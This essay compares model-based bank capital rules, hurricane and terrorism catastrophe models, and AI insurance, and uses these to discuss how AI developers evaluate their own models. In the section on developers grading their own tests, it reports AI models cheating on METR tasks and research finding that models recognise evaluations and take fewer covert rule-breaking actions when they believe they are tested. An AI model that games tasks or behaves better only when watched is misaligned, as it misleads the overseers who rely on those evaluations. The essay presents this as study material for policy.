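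- the share of the loan that the bank would lose in a default
- the amount the borrower would owe at that point
- the time left until the loan falls due.

In the simpler version the bank estimates only the first number and the regulator supplies the rest, while in the advanced version the bank estimates them all. The regulator fixes the formula in both.

The table shows its results for loans to large companies with two and a half years to run, assuming the bank loses 45% of what it is owed in a default.

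| Estimated chance of default | Risk weight | Capital per £100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 70% | £5.60 |
| 1% | 92% | £7.40 |
| 2.5% | 122% | £9.80 |
| 3% | 128% | £10.30 |

A bank that lowers its estimate of a borrower's chance of default from 1% to 0.5% saves £1.80 of capital per £100 lent, while lowering it from 3% to 2.5% saves only 50p. The same reduction therefore saves more capital on loans to safer borrowers.

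### One bank under four rules

Suppose a bank has exposures of 1,000.

| Rule | Calculation | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| 8% of risk-weighted assets, average weight 50% | 1,000 × 50% × 8% | 40 |
| The same, average weight 20% | 1,000 × 20% × 8% | 16 |
| Leverage ratio of 3% | 1,000 × 3% | 30 |
| Output floor of 72.5%, standardized weight 50% | 1,000 × 50% × 72.5% × 8% | 29 |

If the standardized risk weights average 50% and the bank's own models produce 20%, using the models cuts its capital requirement from 40 to 16 for the same loans. A loss of 2% of its assets would then make it insolvent.

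In 2017 the Basel Committee added the output floor, which sets a bank's risk-weighted assets at no less than 72.5% of what the standardized weights would give, so internal models can lower them by at most 27.5%. The bank must satisfy all the rules at once, so in this example it needs 30.

The floor and the leverage ratio require similar amounts of capital in this example only because the standardized weight is 50%. With a standardized weight of 70% the floor would require 40.6, and with 20% it would require 11.6, while the leverage ratio would require 30 in both cases. The European Union is phasing the floor in, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030. At the 55% that applies in 2026, the floor in the example requires 22. American law has been stricter since 2010, when Congress stopped large banks from using their models to go below the general requirements that apply to other banks.

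### Two ratios that moved apart

*Epilogue*, the last chapter of a history of bank capital, compares the 13 largest commercial banks in Britain, Switzerland and the United States in 2000 and 2006, before the crisis. Their capital rose as a share of risk-weighted assets but fell as a share of total assets, which can happen only if the average risk weight falls. It fell from 51% to 46% at the British banks, from 74% to 68% at the American banks, and from 25% to 16% at the two Swiss banks, UBS and Credit Suisse.

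UBS called itself "one of the best capitalised financial institutions in the world" in its 2006 annual report. But both Swiss banks were as indebted as they had ever been, measured by the unweighted ratio of capital to assets. Their risk weights may have fallen because they had bought safer assets or because they had changed how they measured risk, and it is impossible to tell which from the totals. UBS's mortgage losses suggest that some of its assets were riskier than their weights implied. To find out whether banks understate risk, economists needed cases where two estimates of the same risk had different effects on required capital.

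### German loans

Germany provided such a case in 2007, when it introduced Basel II. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) used data from the central bank's register of large loans. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data applied to use internal models, but those 45 held about half the loans. They switched one portfolio at a time, because a bank had to use a model internally for three years before the supervisor would approve it. For several years, the same bank therefore had some loans whose capital depended on its own estimates and others for which the estimates made no difference to capital.

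| Loans of the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Capital set by the bank's model | Awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual yearly default rate | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.9% | 7.7% |

The banks gave the lower estimates to the loans that defaulted more often. The borrowers in the two groups might have differed, so the economists also looked at companies that had both kinds of loan in the same year, usually from different banks. The estimated chance of default should be the same for both loans, because it describes the company, not the contract. But it was 22% to 45% lower for the loans whose capital requirements depended on it.

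Banks also charged more interest on those loans, which suggests that they knew the true risk. This part of the study is less certain because the economists had to infer interest rates from companies' accounts and repayments, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. A bank might also charge more because the borrower has few alternatives.

Behn and colleagues tested whether banks understated risk to save capital. If so, the understatement should be largest among safe borrowers, where the formula's capital requirement rises fastest with estimated risk. For the safer half of companies, banks underestimated defaults by about one percentage point more when their own model set the capital requirement. For the riskier half, there was no significant difference. The gap between risk weights and losses was also widest under the advanced version of the rules, which gives banks the most discretion.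 The banks with models then expanded their lending by about 9% relative to the others. In the 2022 journal version, Behn and colleagues again conclude that banks underreported risk, and did so more where they gained more from it.

### Different banks, same loan

American supervisors collect risk estimates from all the large banks that share a syndicated loan (one loan funded by several banks). Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared 15 banks' estimates for 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. On average, the most optimistic bank's estimate of the chance of default was 25% below the median for the same loan, and the most cautious bank's was 69% above it.

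Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Across whole portfolios, the gap in reported risk between low-capital and high-capital banks was as large as one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted assets by about a third. The tendency was stronger for large loans and for companies without publicly traded shares, where outsiders have less information to check an estimate against. The same bank also tended to report lower risk when it had less capital, so the pattern isn't only because some banks are bolder than others.

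Plosser and Santos compared banks' estimates with each other, not with actual defaults, so their study cannot show which estimates were right. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, made a similar comparison of nine large American banks. They also found wide disagreement, but only a few banks set default probabilities systematically higher or lower than the rest. Much of the spread may therefore be honest disagreement. But noise does not easily explain a link between low capital and low estimates, which Plosser and Santos still found in their final version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018).

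Both research teams based predictions on the curve in the credit formula, but the predictions differed. Behn and colleagues expected the most understatement for safe borrowers, because a small cut in estimated risk saves a lot of capital there. Plosser and Santos expected larger distortions for risky borrowers, because saving the same amount of capital takes a bigger cut, and they found that pattern. Since the curve can be used to support either pattern, it is weak evidence, and the comparisons within the same company or the same loan deserve more trust.

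### Trading losses

Trading losses test a bank's risk model more directly because they appear the next day. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted the days on which large American, European and Canadian banks lost more than their own value-at-risk (VaR) estimates. A correct 99% model should produce about 0.63 such days a quarter. The average over 497 quarterly reports from 2002 to 2013 was 0.54, close to the expected rate, but it was 0.09 before the crisis, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 afterwards.

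When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more VaR breaches in the next quarter. A bank with less capital may well take more risk, but an honestly reported VaR would rise with that risk, so the number of breaches would not change.

A bank's models might simply get worse after a bad quarter. To distinguish this from gaming, the economists used the penalty that begins at five breaches a year. A bank with four breaches has a strong reason to report a cautious VaR and avoid a fifth, while a bank with five already faces much of the extra supervision. Model quality should not change sharply between four and five breaches, but banks just above the line had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just below it. The link between low capital and breaches was also stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, so the reports were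 less reliable at the times supervisors most needed them.

### JPMorgan's new model

American investigators had more direct evidence of motive at JPMorgan Chase than the averages used in these studies, because they could read the bank's emails and listen to its calls. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which managed $350 billion of surplus deposits, had built a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when companies default or come closer to defaulting. The office lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

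In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit four days in a row. On 30 January it switched to a new model that halved its VaR, according to the business-school case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), a Naked Capitalism blog post on the Senate's findings, adds that the bank did not get the required approval from its regulator and that the lower figure let the traders take on much more risk.

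JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that a spreadsheet in the new model mistakenly divided the change in rates by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 1.0 to 1.1, the correct calculation gives a change of 9.5% and the faulty one gives 4.8%, so the error roughly halved measured volatility.

JPMorgan told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had nothing to disclose because the change was temporary and it had returned to the old model before its quarterly report in May, according to a press report reproduced in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn’t Require Prior Disclosure*. The error fits the pattern in the academic studies even if nobody planned it. Analysts had complained that the old model overstated risk, and a new model that produced the lower figure they hoped for got less scrutiny than one that raised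 the figure would have. The subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate any new model that substantially lowers measured risk.

### The case for simple rules

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's head of financial stability, argued in 2012 that this kind of regulation had become too complicated to work. In *The Dog and the Frisbee*, he and Vasileios Madouros pointed out that a dog can catch a frisbee by following a simple rule, without calculating its flight. The Basel rules had grown from 30 pages in 1988 to 616 in 2010. They argued that a complicated rule fitted to little data often predicts worse than a crude one, because it also fits chance features of the sample. The leverage ratio separated banks that later failed from those that survived among about 100 of the world's largest at the end of 2006, while the risk-weighted ratio did not.

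The leverage ratio may have had this advantage partly because few of those banks had to meet a leverage requirement in 2006. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a target. A bank can meet a required leverage ratio by changing what it owns, which makes the ratio a worse predictor.

The main objection to a leverage ratio is that it rewards banks for holding risky assets. Suppose a bank can put 1,000 into government bonds, which earn 5 a year after funding costs, or into risky loans, which earn 20 on average but lose 60 in a bad year. A 3% leverage ratio requires 30 of capital for either. The bonds return 17% on that capital and the loans 67%, so the owners prefer the loans, and the first bad year makes the bank insolvent. With a risk weight of 100%, the bank must hold 80 of capital against the loans, which lowers their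 return to 25% and lets the bank survive the bad year.

Using the two rules together does not remove this incentive entirely. In the earlier example, the bank with an average weight of 20% needed 16 in capital under the risk-weighted rule and 30 under the leverage ratio. It can replace about 219 of its 1,000 in assets with loans weighted at 100% before the risk-weighted requirement reaches 30, and until then the extra risk requires no extra capital. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang studied European banks in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (2017) and found that those close to the limit did take somewhat more risk, but that the extra capital more than made up for it.

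The leverage ratio would have helped UBS less than supporters of the rule might hope. A 3% ratio would have required $1.5 billion of capital against the bank's $50 billion of super senior mortgage investments, which it wrote down by $21.7 billion. Some economists therefore want a much higher ratio. Miller (2024), in *ChatGPT 4.0 on Simple, Higher Regulatory Capital Requirements*, favours 15% and cites a proposal by Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig for 20% to 30%. A 30% ratio would have required $15 billion against UBS's holdings, still less than the write-down, but it would also have made them far less attractive to buy.

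Miller had a chatbot draft such rules to show how short they could be. Its 15% version requires banks to value all their assets at current market prices. Much of the difficulty is in that valuation, because a simple ratio removes the bank's discretion over risk weights but not over what its assets are worth. UBS's mortgage investments had hardly any market by late 2007. JPMorgan's traders hid losses for months by choosing favourable prices for their derivatives, which would have made a leverage ratio look better too.

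### The American changes of 2025–26

The United States has loosened its leverage rule. Its eight largest banking groups had to hold capital of at least 5% of total exposure to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses, and their main banking subsidiaries needed 6%. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators replaced these figures with 3% plus half of each group's surcharge for systemic importance, and capped the total at 4% for the subsidiaries. The change took full effect in April 2026. It lowered the requirement for the groups from 5% to between 3.5% and about 4.2%.

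The regulators wanted the leverage ratio to be a backstop to the risk-weighted rules. When it is the stricter rule, a bank needs as much capital for a Treasury bond as for a risky loan. The regulators argued that this discouraged banks from trading Treasuries, especially in a crisis. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, voted against the proposal because it would leave the subsidiaries with much less capital. The regulators estimated that the proposal would cut the requirement by about $13 billion for the groups but by more than $200 billion for the subsidiaries. Group-level rules still limit how much of that capital the groups can pay out to shareholders.

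### Developers that grade their own tests

An AI developer that tests its own model against its safety framework benefits from a low result, as a bank does when it estimates its own loan defaults. The developer also decides which tasks to include, how many attempts the model gets, how much effort to put into drawing out the model's best performance and how to score ambiguous runs, all of which can affect the result.

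METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, showed in June 2026 how much the last of these can matter. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The estimate falls if those runs count as failures and rises if they count as successes. METR did not consider the figures robust, and it had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

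If a safety framework required extra safeguards at 40 hours, this scoring decision would determine whether they applied. METR published the whole range, but a developer testing its own model could report one figure and defend it honestly, as banks defended their default estimates.

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, unlike a company that borrows from two banks, which acts the same whichever bank is rating it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use. Shown one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Newer models may be better at recognizing tests.

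In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues examined whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. They looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and edited the models' written reasoning to add or remove the thought that the situation was a test. The models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning included that thought. A good result on such a test may therefore overstate how well a model behaves in ordinary use, even if the developer is honest.

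Behn and colleagues could compare banks' risk estimates with actual defaults, but there is no equivalent record for AI catastrophes. Plosser and Santos needed only several banks' estimates for the same loan. AI developers could be checked in a similar way if several teams tested the same model separately, since a team whose risk estimates were always lower than the others' would stand out. But Plosser and Santos warn that banks that expect such comparisons may report whatever they think the others will report. Separate teams would also agree on a wrong answer if the model recognized all their tests and behaved differently during them.

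### Crude limits for AI

A limit that works like the leverage ratio would depend on something people can count without testing the model. The most obvious candidate is training compute, the number of operations used to train the model. The developer knows the figure, an auditor could check it against hardware and electricity records, and the model cannot influence it. The EU's AI Act already places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, though it does not forbid such models.

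Compute is as poor a measure of what a model can do as total exposure is of the risk in a bank's loans. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that pace, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years, so a fixed limit on compute would constrain capability less and less. A limit would also push developers to get more ability out of each operation, just as a leverage ratio pushes banks towards assets that earn more for the same capital. Developers could, for example, train a small model on a large model's answers or let a model reason for longer when it is used. A large weather-forecasting model might also exceed the limit without being dangerous.

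Regulators could instead restrict access, for example by letting a developer offer a new model to only a hundred vetted organizations for its first six months. This limits the number of people who could misuse the model, which capability tests do not measure. It does not prevent theft, and regulators cannot enforce it once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. It also does not cover the developer's own staff and systems, where a new model is often used first.

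A cap on autonomy would limit what a model may do without a person's approval. An agent might have to stop after an hour, or be barred from spending money, copying itself or reaching the open internet. The rule would be the same whether METR's figure was 11 hours or 270. But a developer could split a long job into many one-hour runs, or have a thousand agents work at once, so the rule would have to count total activity. People who approve hundreds of requests a day may also stop reading them. And the cap would not prevent harms that need no autonomy, such as a model explaining to someone how to make a pathogen.

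The output floor is a precedent for combining these limits with tests. A bank's own model can lower its requirement by at most 27.5%. Similarly, a developer with reassuring test results could be allowed a longer running time or more users, up to a fixed maximum, while bad results could tighten the limits by any amount. The maximum would be harder to choose than the 72.5% floor, because bank regulators could compare their standardized weights with decades of loan losses. Nobody has a similar record of the harm caused by an extra hour of unsupervised work by an AI model.

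## Catastrophe models after Hurricane Andrew

Insurers once had a similar gap in their records for hurricanes. Severe hurricanes are so rare that insurers can learn little from past claims about what the next one will cost. Catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible disasters and estimate the claims from each, appeared in the late 1980s. Most insurers ignored them until Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in August 1992.

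### Pricing hurricanes from past claims

Before Andrew, American insurers mostly priced storms from their own past claims. Hays and Farris, actuaries at State Farm Fire and Casualty, the country's largest home insurer, explain the usual method in *Pricing the Catastrophe Exposure in Homeowners Ratemaking*. An insurer calculated the ratio of its catastrophe claims to its ordinary claims over the previous 20 years or so. In their example the ratio was 23.2%, so an insurer expecting $195 in ordinary claims per policy added $45 for catastrophes.

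Hays and Farris objected that this method ties the charge for storm coverage to unrelated events. If burglaries fall, ordinary claims fall, and the insurer charges less for hurricane coverage too. In their example, the charge for catastrophes fell by 3.6% while the average amount of insurance on a house rose by 4.6%.

The records were also too short. Burger, Fitzgerald and colleagues' *Incorporating a Hurricane Model into Property Ratemaking* counts 61 intense hurricanes that struck the United States between 1900 and 1994, only 17 of them in the 35 years for which the industry had claims data on home insurance. Over roughly the same years, the population density of the South Atlantic coast more than doubled, so old claims understated what the same storm would cost later. A single storm could also distort the average. After Hurricane Hugo hit South Carolina in 1989, the method indicated much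 higher prices there, although Hugo had not made the next hurricane any more likely.

Insurers in Florida often added the same "hurricane load factor" to policies on the coast and inland, according to the Florida Office of Insurance Regulation's *The Property Insurance Market in Florida 2004* (2005). They were also competing for customers in a growing state during a quiet period for hurricanes, and premiums fell to or below the level needed to cover the risk.

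### Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew came ashore about 20 miles south of downtown Miami on 24 August 1992. It cost insurers about $15.5 billion, almost four times as much as Hugo, the previous record hurricane. The Florida regulator recalls that insurers had believed a single hurricane could cost them at most about $8 billion.

Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) gives a range of 11 to 16 for the number of insurers that failed after Hurricane Andrew. *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (Stipp, 1997) puts the number at 12 and their unpaid claims at $400 million. State Farm Fire, which employed Hays and Farris, lost $4 billion and was insolvent until its parent company added capital.

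Karen Clark founded Applied Insurance Research (AIR) in 1987 to sell a hurricane model. It had about 30 clients, mostly reinsurers in London. PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016) reports that at the start of the 1992 hurricane season, AIR's model showed that a major hurricane hitting Miami could cost insurers more than $30 billion, a figure few people believed.

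Within hours of Andrew's landfall, Clark faxed her clients an estimate of $13 billion or more. One client bet her five pounds that the cost would not exceed $6 billion. Clark admitted in Insurance Journal's *The Phones Started Ringing Right Away* (2022) that she and her colleagues had doubts about their figure.

Her estimate was about 16% below the final cost. AIR already knew roughly where the storm had landed and how strong it was, so the estimate tested how well the model turned a given storm into a loss, but not whether it was right about how often such storms come. In November, Clark (1992) warned in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that Andrew was neither a rare event nor the worst case, and that a severe hurricane on Long Island and in New England, like the one in 1938, could cost more than $20 billion.

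### The four modules

*A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (Clark, 1986) had already described how such a model works. The model has four modules.

The first module simulates events. Clark used records of the hurricanes that struck the United States from 1900 to 1985. For each simulated year, her model drew a number of hurricanes and a landfall for each one. It then drew each storm's central pressure, the distance from its centre to the strongest winds, its forward speed and its direction. Some stretches of coast had no hurricane in those 86 years. Clark did not assume that they never would, so she averaged each stretch's hurricane frequency with those of its neighbours. Meteorologists set limits on how extreme each simulated storm could be, and Clark acknowledged that this was somewhat subjective.

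The second module calculates the local hazard, which for a hurricane is mainly the wind speed in each postal district. Wind weakens with distance from the band of strongest winds and with time since landfall. A rival model from Risk Management Solutions (RMS), which Burger and colleagues used, also accounted for rough ground and nearby buildings.

The third module estimates damage with a damage ratio, the cost of repairing a building divided by the cost of rebuilding it. The ratio for each type of building is based on engineers' input and past claims, and it depends on the wind speed, the construction and the number of storeys.

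The fourth module applies the terms of the insurance policy. Suppose a house would cost $200,000 to rebuild and is insured for that amount. The damage ratio at the local wind speed is 15%, so repairs cost $30,000. If the owner pays the first 2% of the insured value, or $4,000, the insurer pays $26,000. Adding up the payments on all the insurer's policies gives its loss from that storm.

Clark's model repeated these steps for 2,000 simulated years. RMS instead combined a few typical values of each storm characteristic in every possible way, which gave 6,696 storms, each with its own probability.

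### The exceedance curve

The result is a long list of events, each with a probability and a loss. The table shows five made-up events that happen independently, each at most once a year, with losses in millions of dollars.

| Event | Chance per year | Insured loss | Chance × loss | Chance of an event at least this costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe hurricane, city | 0.2% | 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% |
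| Severe hurricane, suburbs | 1% | 1,500 | 15 | 1.2% |
| Severe hurricane, rural coast | 2% | 400 | 8 | 3.2% |
| Weak hurricane, city | 3% | 200 | 6 | 6.1% |
| Weak hurricane, rural coast | 10% | 40 | 4 | 15.5% |

The fourth column adds up to 43, so the insurer should expect to pay $43 million a year on average.

The last column gives the exceedance curve, which is the insurer's chance of losing each amount or more in a year. The chance of an event costing at least $1,500 million is the chance that at least one of the first two events happens, or 1 − 0.998 × 0.99 = 1.2%.

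The 1-in-100 loss is the insurer's 99% value-at-risk over one year. Here it is $1,500 million, because only the first event costs more and it has a 0.2% chance of happening. Insurers often use this figure, which they call a probable maximum loss, to decide how much reinsurance to buy.

In Clark's 1986 example, a company with $7.2 billion of insured property had an average yearly loss of $9 million and a 1-in-100 loss of $118 million. An insurer that planned for an average year would have prepared for less than a tenth of the 1-in-100 loss.

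The 1-in-100 loss is a value-at-risk, so it does not depend on the size of the losses beyond it. It would be the same if the first event cost $50 billion. Clark herself later criticized the industry's focus on probable maximum losses in an interview with PropertyCasualty360 (2012).

The curve also depends heavily on frequencies that nobody can measure well. If the suburban hurricane had a yearly chance of 0.7% instead of 1%, the 1-in-100 loss in the table would drop to $400 million. In a model with thousands of events the change would be smoother, but modelers still could not tell from the records which figure was right. An 86-year record has a 42% chance of containing no such storm if the true yearly chance is 1%, and 55% if it is 0.7%.

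### Florida, Bermuda and catastrophe bonds

After Andrew, the price of catastrophe reinsurance rose by as much as 100%. Investors put $4 billion into eight new reinsurers in Bermuda, which relied on catastrophe models from the start. Before Andrew, many reinsurers had sold cover with no upper limit, and some had passed risks to one another until they ended up covering themselves. The new companies capped what they would pay for each event. They also used models to check whether a new contract would lose money in the same simulated storms as their existing ones.

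Price wars continued despite better models. By 1997, after several years of low hurricane losses, an executive at one of the Bermuda companies complained to Stipp that competitors were selling cover for less than the expected claims.

Models also became a political issue in Florida, because insurers used them to justify higher prices. The state's insurance commissioner vowed not to let consumers "become hostage to a computer". In 1995 Florida had set up the Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, a panel of independent experts that reviews the models insurers use to set hurricane premiums. By 2004 it was reviewing them every year (Insurance Journal, 2004). The commission can check a model's meteorology, engineering and statistics, but the historical record is too short to check a 1-in-100 loss. It reviewed only hurricane models, so it did not check AIR's model of severe thunderstorms,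 which an insurer was using to set rates.

The state also created a fund, which policyholders pay for, to reimburse insurers for part of their hurricane losses. In 2004 it could pay up to $15 billion after insurers had borne the first $4.5 billion.

Catastrophe bonds let investors outside the insurance industry take on some of the risk. Suppose an insurer raises $100 million from investors for three years and puts it in safe assets. Each year the investors receive the interest on those assets plus $6 million from the insurer. If a hurricane costs more than an agreed amount, the insurer keeps the $100 million. If the modeled chance of that is 2% a year, investors lose $2 million a year on average, which leaves them $4 million of the insurer's annual payment for bearing the risk.

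The insurer already has the money when the hurricane hits, whereas a reinsurer might fail. But investors rely on the modelled 2%, because few bonds have a long enough history to check it. Investors can also lose money without a hurricane, as they did during the Long-Term Capital Management crisis.

### How well the models have done

In 2004 four hurricanes cost Florida insurers about as much as Andrew had, after adjusting for inflation, but only one insurer had become insolvent by the following March. Models are part of the reason, but insurers had also raised prices, made homeowners bear more of each loss and gained the protection of the state fund. The damage was also spread across the state, not concentrated in the south as Andrew's had been.

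Modelling firms' first estimates for Hurricane Katrina in 2005 were mostly well below the final insured loss of about $40 billion. Most of the damage came from storm surge and flooding, but the RMS model that Burger and colleagues described in the 1990s calculated damage from wind gusts alone. Standard home policies cover wind but not flooding, so insurers and homeowners went to court over which had destroyed a house. Insured losses therefore depended partly on court rulings, which even a perfect simulation of the storm could not have predicted.

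In 2006 RMS also changed how it estimated hurricane frequency, replacing the long-run average with a five-year forecast based on the judgement of a panel of hurricane scientists. Hurricane activity rises and falls over decades, and a warming climate makes the past a worse guide. The change made the model more responsive to new science but made the frequencies harder to check.

Modelling firms still disagree widely about losses. RMS (now part of Moody's) and Verisk, which now owns AIR, estimate that Andrew would cost insurers about $100 billion if it struck today on the same track. Clark's present firm, Karen Clark & Company, estimates $70 billion. The first estimate is more than 40% higher, though the storm's track and strength are known. The gap must therefore come from how the firms model the wind, the buildings, the insured values or the policy terms, rather than from different views about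 how often hurricanes strike. Estimates of a 1-in-100 loss also differ because firms disagree about that frequency.

Catastrophe models are still the industry's standard tool in 2026. Clark said in Claims Journal's *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew* (2017) that their basic structure had not changed since before Andrew. By 2022 some reinsurers no longer fully trusted the models' estimates, so they multiplied them by rough adjustment factors. In the 2026 Insurance Journal article, an analyst who started at RMS in 1998 writes that insurers often enter outdated property values or the wrong type of building into the models.

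Insurers have survived larger losses since Andrew. Verisk's *Modeling Natural and Man-Made Catastrophe* credits modelling with preventing any insurer from becoming insolvent in 2011, when disasters cost the industry $110 billion. Verisk sells catastrophe models, and its account leaves out AMI, a New Zealand insurer that the government had to rescue that year after the Christchurch earthquakes.

### Terrorism after 2001

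Before 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, even after attacks that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The 11 September attacks cost them $32.5 billion, more than any previous event in insurance history. Many then excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that the premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

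Modelling firms soon began selling terrorism models with the same four modules. The hazard module calculates the pressure from a bomb, or how far a chemical spreads in the wind. The event module was difficult to build because there had been too few attacks to estimate their frequency. AIR asked a panel of former officials from the FBI, the CIA and other agencies to judge how often attacks might happen and which targets and weapons they might involve.

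Terrorists, unlike hurricanes, can also react to precautions. Suppose an attacker attempts a bombing with a 2% chance per year, picks one of two buildings at random and succeeds 60% of the time. The yearly chance of a successful attack is 1.2%. If one owner installs barriers that cut the success rate there to 20%, a model that keeps the frequency of attempts at each building fixed would reduce the total to 0.8%. But if the attacker switches to the other building, the total stays at 1.2%, all of it at the neighbour's building.

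Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risk, reports that underwriters are very uncertain about terrorism models but consider them better than nothing.

Insurers can limit their losses from terrorism without knowing how often attacks will happen. An insurer can calculate what it would pay if a truck bomb of a given size exploded at each address it covers, and refuse new policies where the total is too high. This prevents one attack of that size from bankrupting the company, but it isn't enough to set premiums.

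### The public backstop

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in 2002 to bring terrorism cover back. Insurers must offer it to businesses, and the government shares the largest losses without charging a premium in advance. The 2019 renewal, which runs to the end of 2027, applies when a certified attack costs the industry more than $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the types of insurance the Act covers. It then pays 20% of the remaining loss and the government pays 80%.

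Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in such premiums and faces claims of $700 million. It pays the first $200 million and $100 million of the remaining $500 million, and the government pays the other $400 million. The government can later recover money through surcharges on policyholders. Once the industry's losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor insurers that have paid their deductibles owe anything more, so policyholders bear the losses beyond that point.

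Congress has gradually shifted more of the cost to insurers. In 2003 the deductible was 7% of premiums and the government paid 90% of the rest. In the programme's first twenty years the Treasury never certified an attack, so nobody knows how well the arrangement would work.

The Treasury collects data from insurers every year and has asked them to estimate their losses from a scenario it writes. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes the scenario from the 2024 request. A car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the wind carries the caesium about 10 kilometres north-east. Insurers must estimate their claims for property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

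The Treasury therefore specifies the attack and much of the hazard. Each insurer then uses its own records to work out the damage and claims, so nobody has to estimate how likely the attack is.

### Physics and judgement

| Module | Hurricane | Terrorist attack |
|---|---|---|
| Events | A century of storm records, adjusted by experts | Expert judgement about attackers |
| Local hazard | Physics of wind and water | Physics of blasts and of how substances spread |
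| Vulnerability | Engineering studies and many past claims | Engineering and medical studies, few past claims |
| Insured loss | Policy terms and court rulings | The same, plus the government's share |

Carpenter and colleagues propose using the Treasury's method for frontier AI. An agency would write a detailed scenario, and underwriters would estimate its probability and cost. The agency would then publish the results and write the next scenario. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the system shuts down. Writing many such scenarios should reduce the risk of overlooking a possible disaster, which was the insurers' main failure before 2001.

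In the subway example, toxicologists could estimate the harm from a given dose, and passenger records could show how many people might receive it. But an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes has no measure like dose or wind speed from which to estimate harm, so more of the modules would have to rely on judgement. The proposal also goes further than the Treasury's request by asking underwriters for a probability. Terrorism modellers have estimated such probabilities for over twenty years, but there have been too few large attacks to show whether their estimates are right.

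## Insuring AI losses that have no history

Insurers have few past claims and no catastrophe model to help them decide how to handle AI losses. Some are excluding these losses from ordinary business policies, while others sell policies specifically for them. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) maps this market by comparing 55 ways AI can cause a loss with 26 insurance products and exclusion clauses.

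### Exclusions and specialist policies

Insurers wrote most business policies without AI in mind. If a company's chatbot gives a customer ruinous advice, the company might claim under its general liability, professional liability or cyber policy, even if none of them mentions AI. Leung and colleagues call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" problem that insurers noticed when the NotPetya malware spread in 2017 and companies claimed for cyberattacks under policies that did not mention such attacks. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, responded by requiring policies to state clearly whether they covered cyber losses. Insurers have a reason to avoid silence because courts tend to rule for the policyholder when a contract is ambiguous.

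Since 1 January 2026, American insurers that use Verisk's standard policy wording have been able to add optional clauses excluding generative AI from general liability policies, which cover injury to other people and damage to their property. The clauses exclude losses "arising out of" generative AI, so their scope depends heavily on how courts read that phrase. Leung and colleagues count only three of their 55 threats as clearly excluded, but warn that a literal reading would exclude many more.

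The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, and it rules out coverage for 39 of the 55 threats. Five other insurers, including AIG and Cincinnati Financial, filed their own exclusions in 2025 and 2026.

Specialist insurers sell cover for some of the same losses. Armilla launched an AI liability policy in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million for harm caused by AI agents, and links the cover to an audit of the customer's system. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has instead insured companies' guarantees about how well their AI will perform. For example, a software company might guarantee that its AI will catch 95% of fraudulent payments. If fraudsters change their methods and the AI catches only 80%,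 the company compensates its customers and Munich Re bears the cost.

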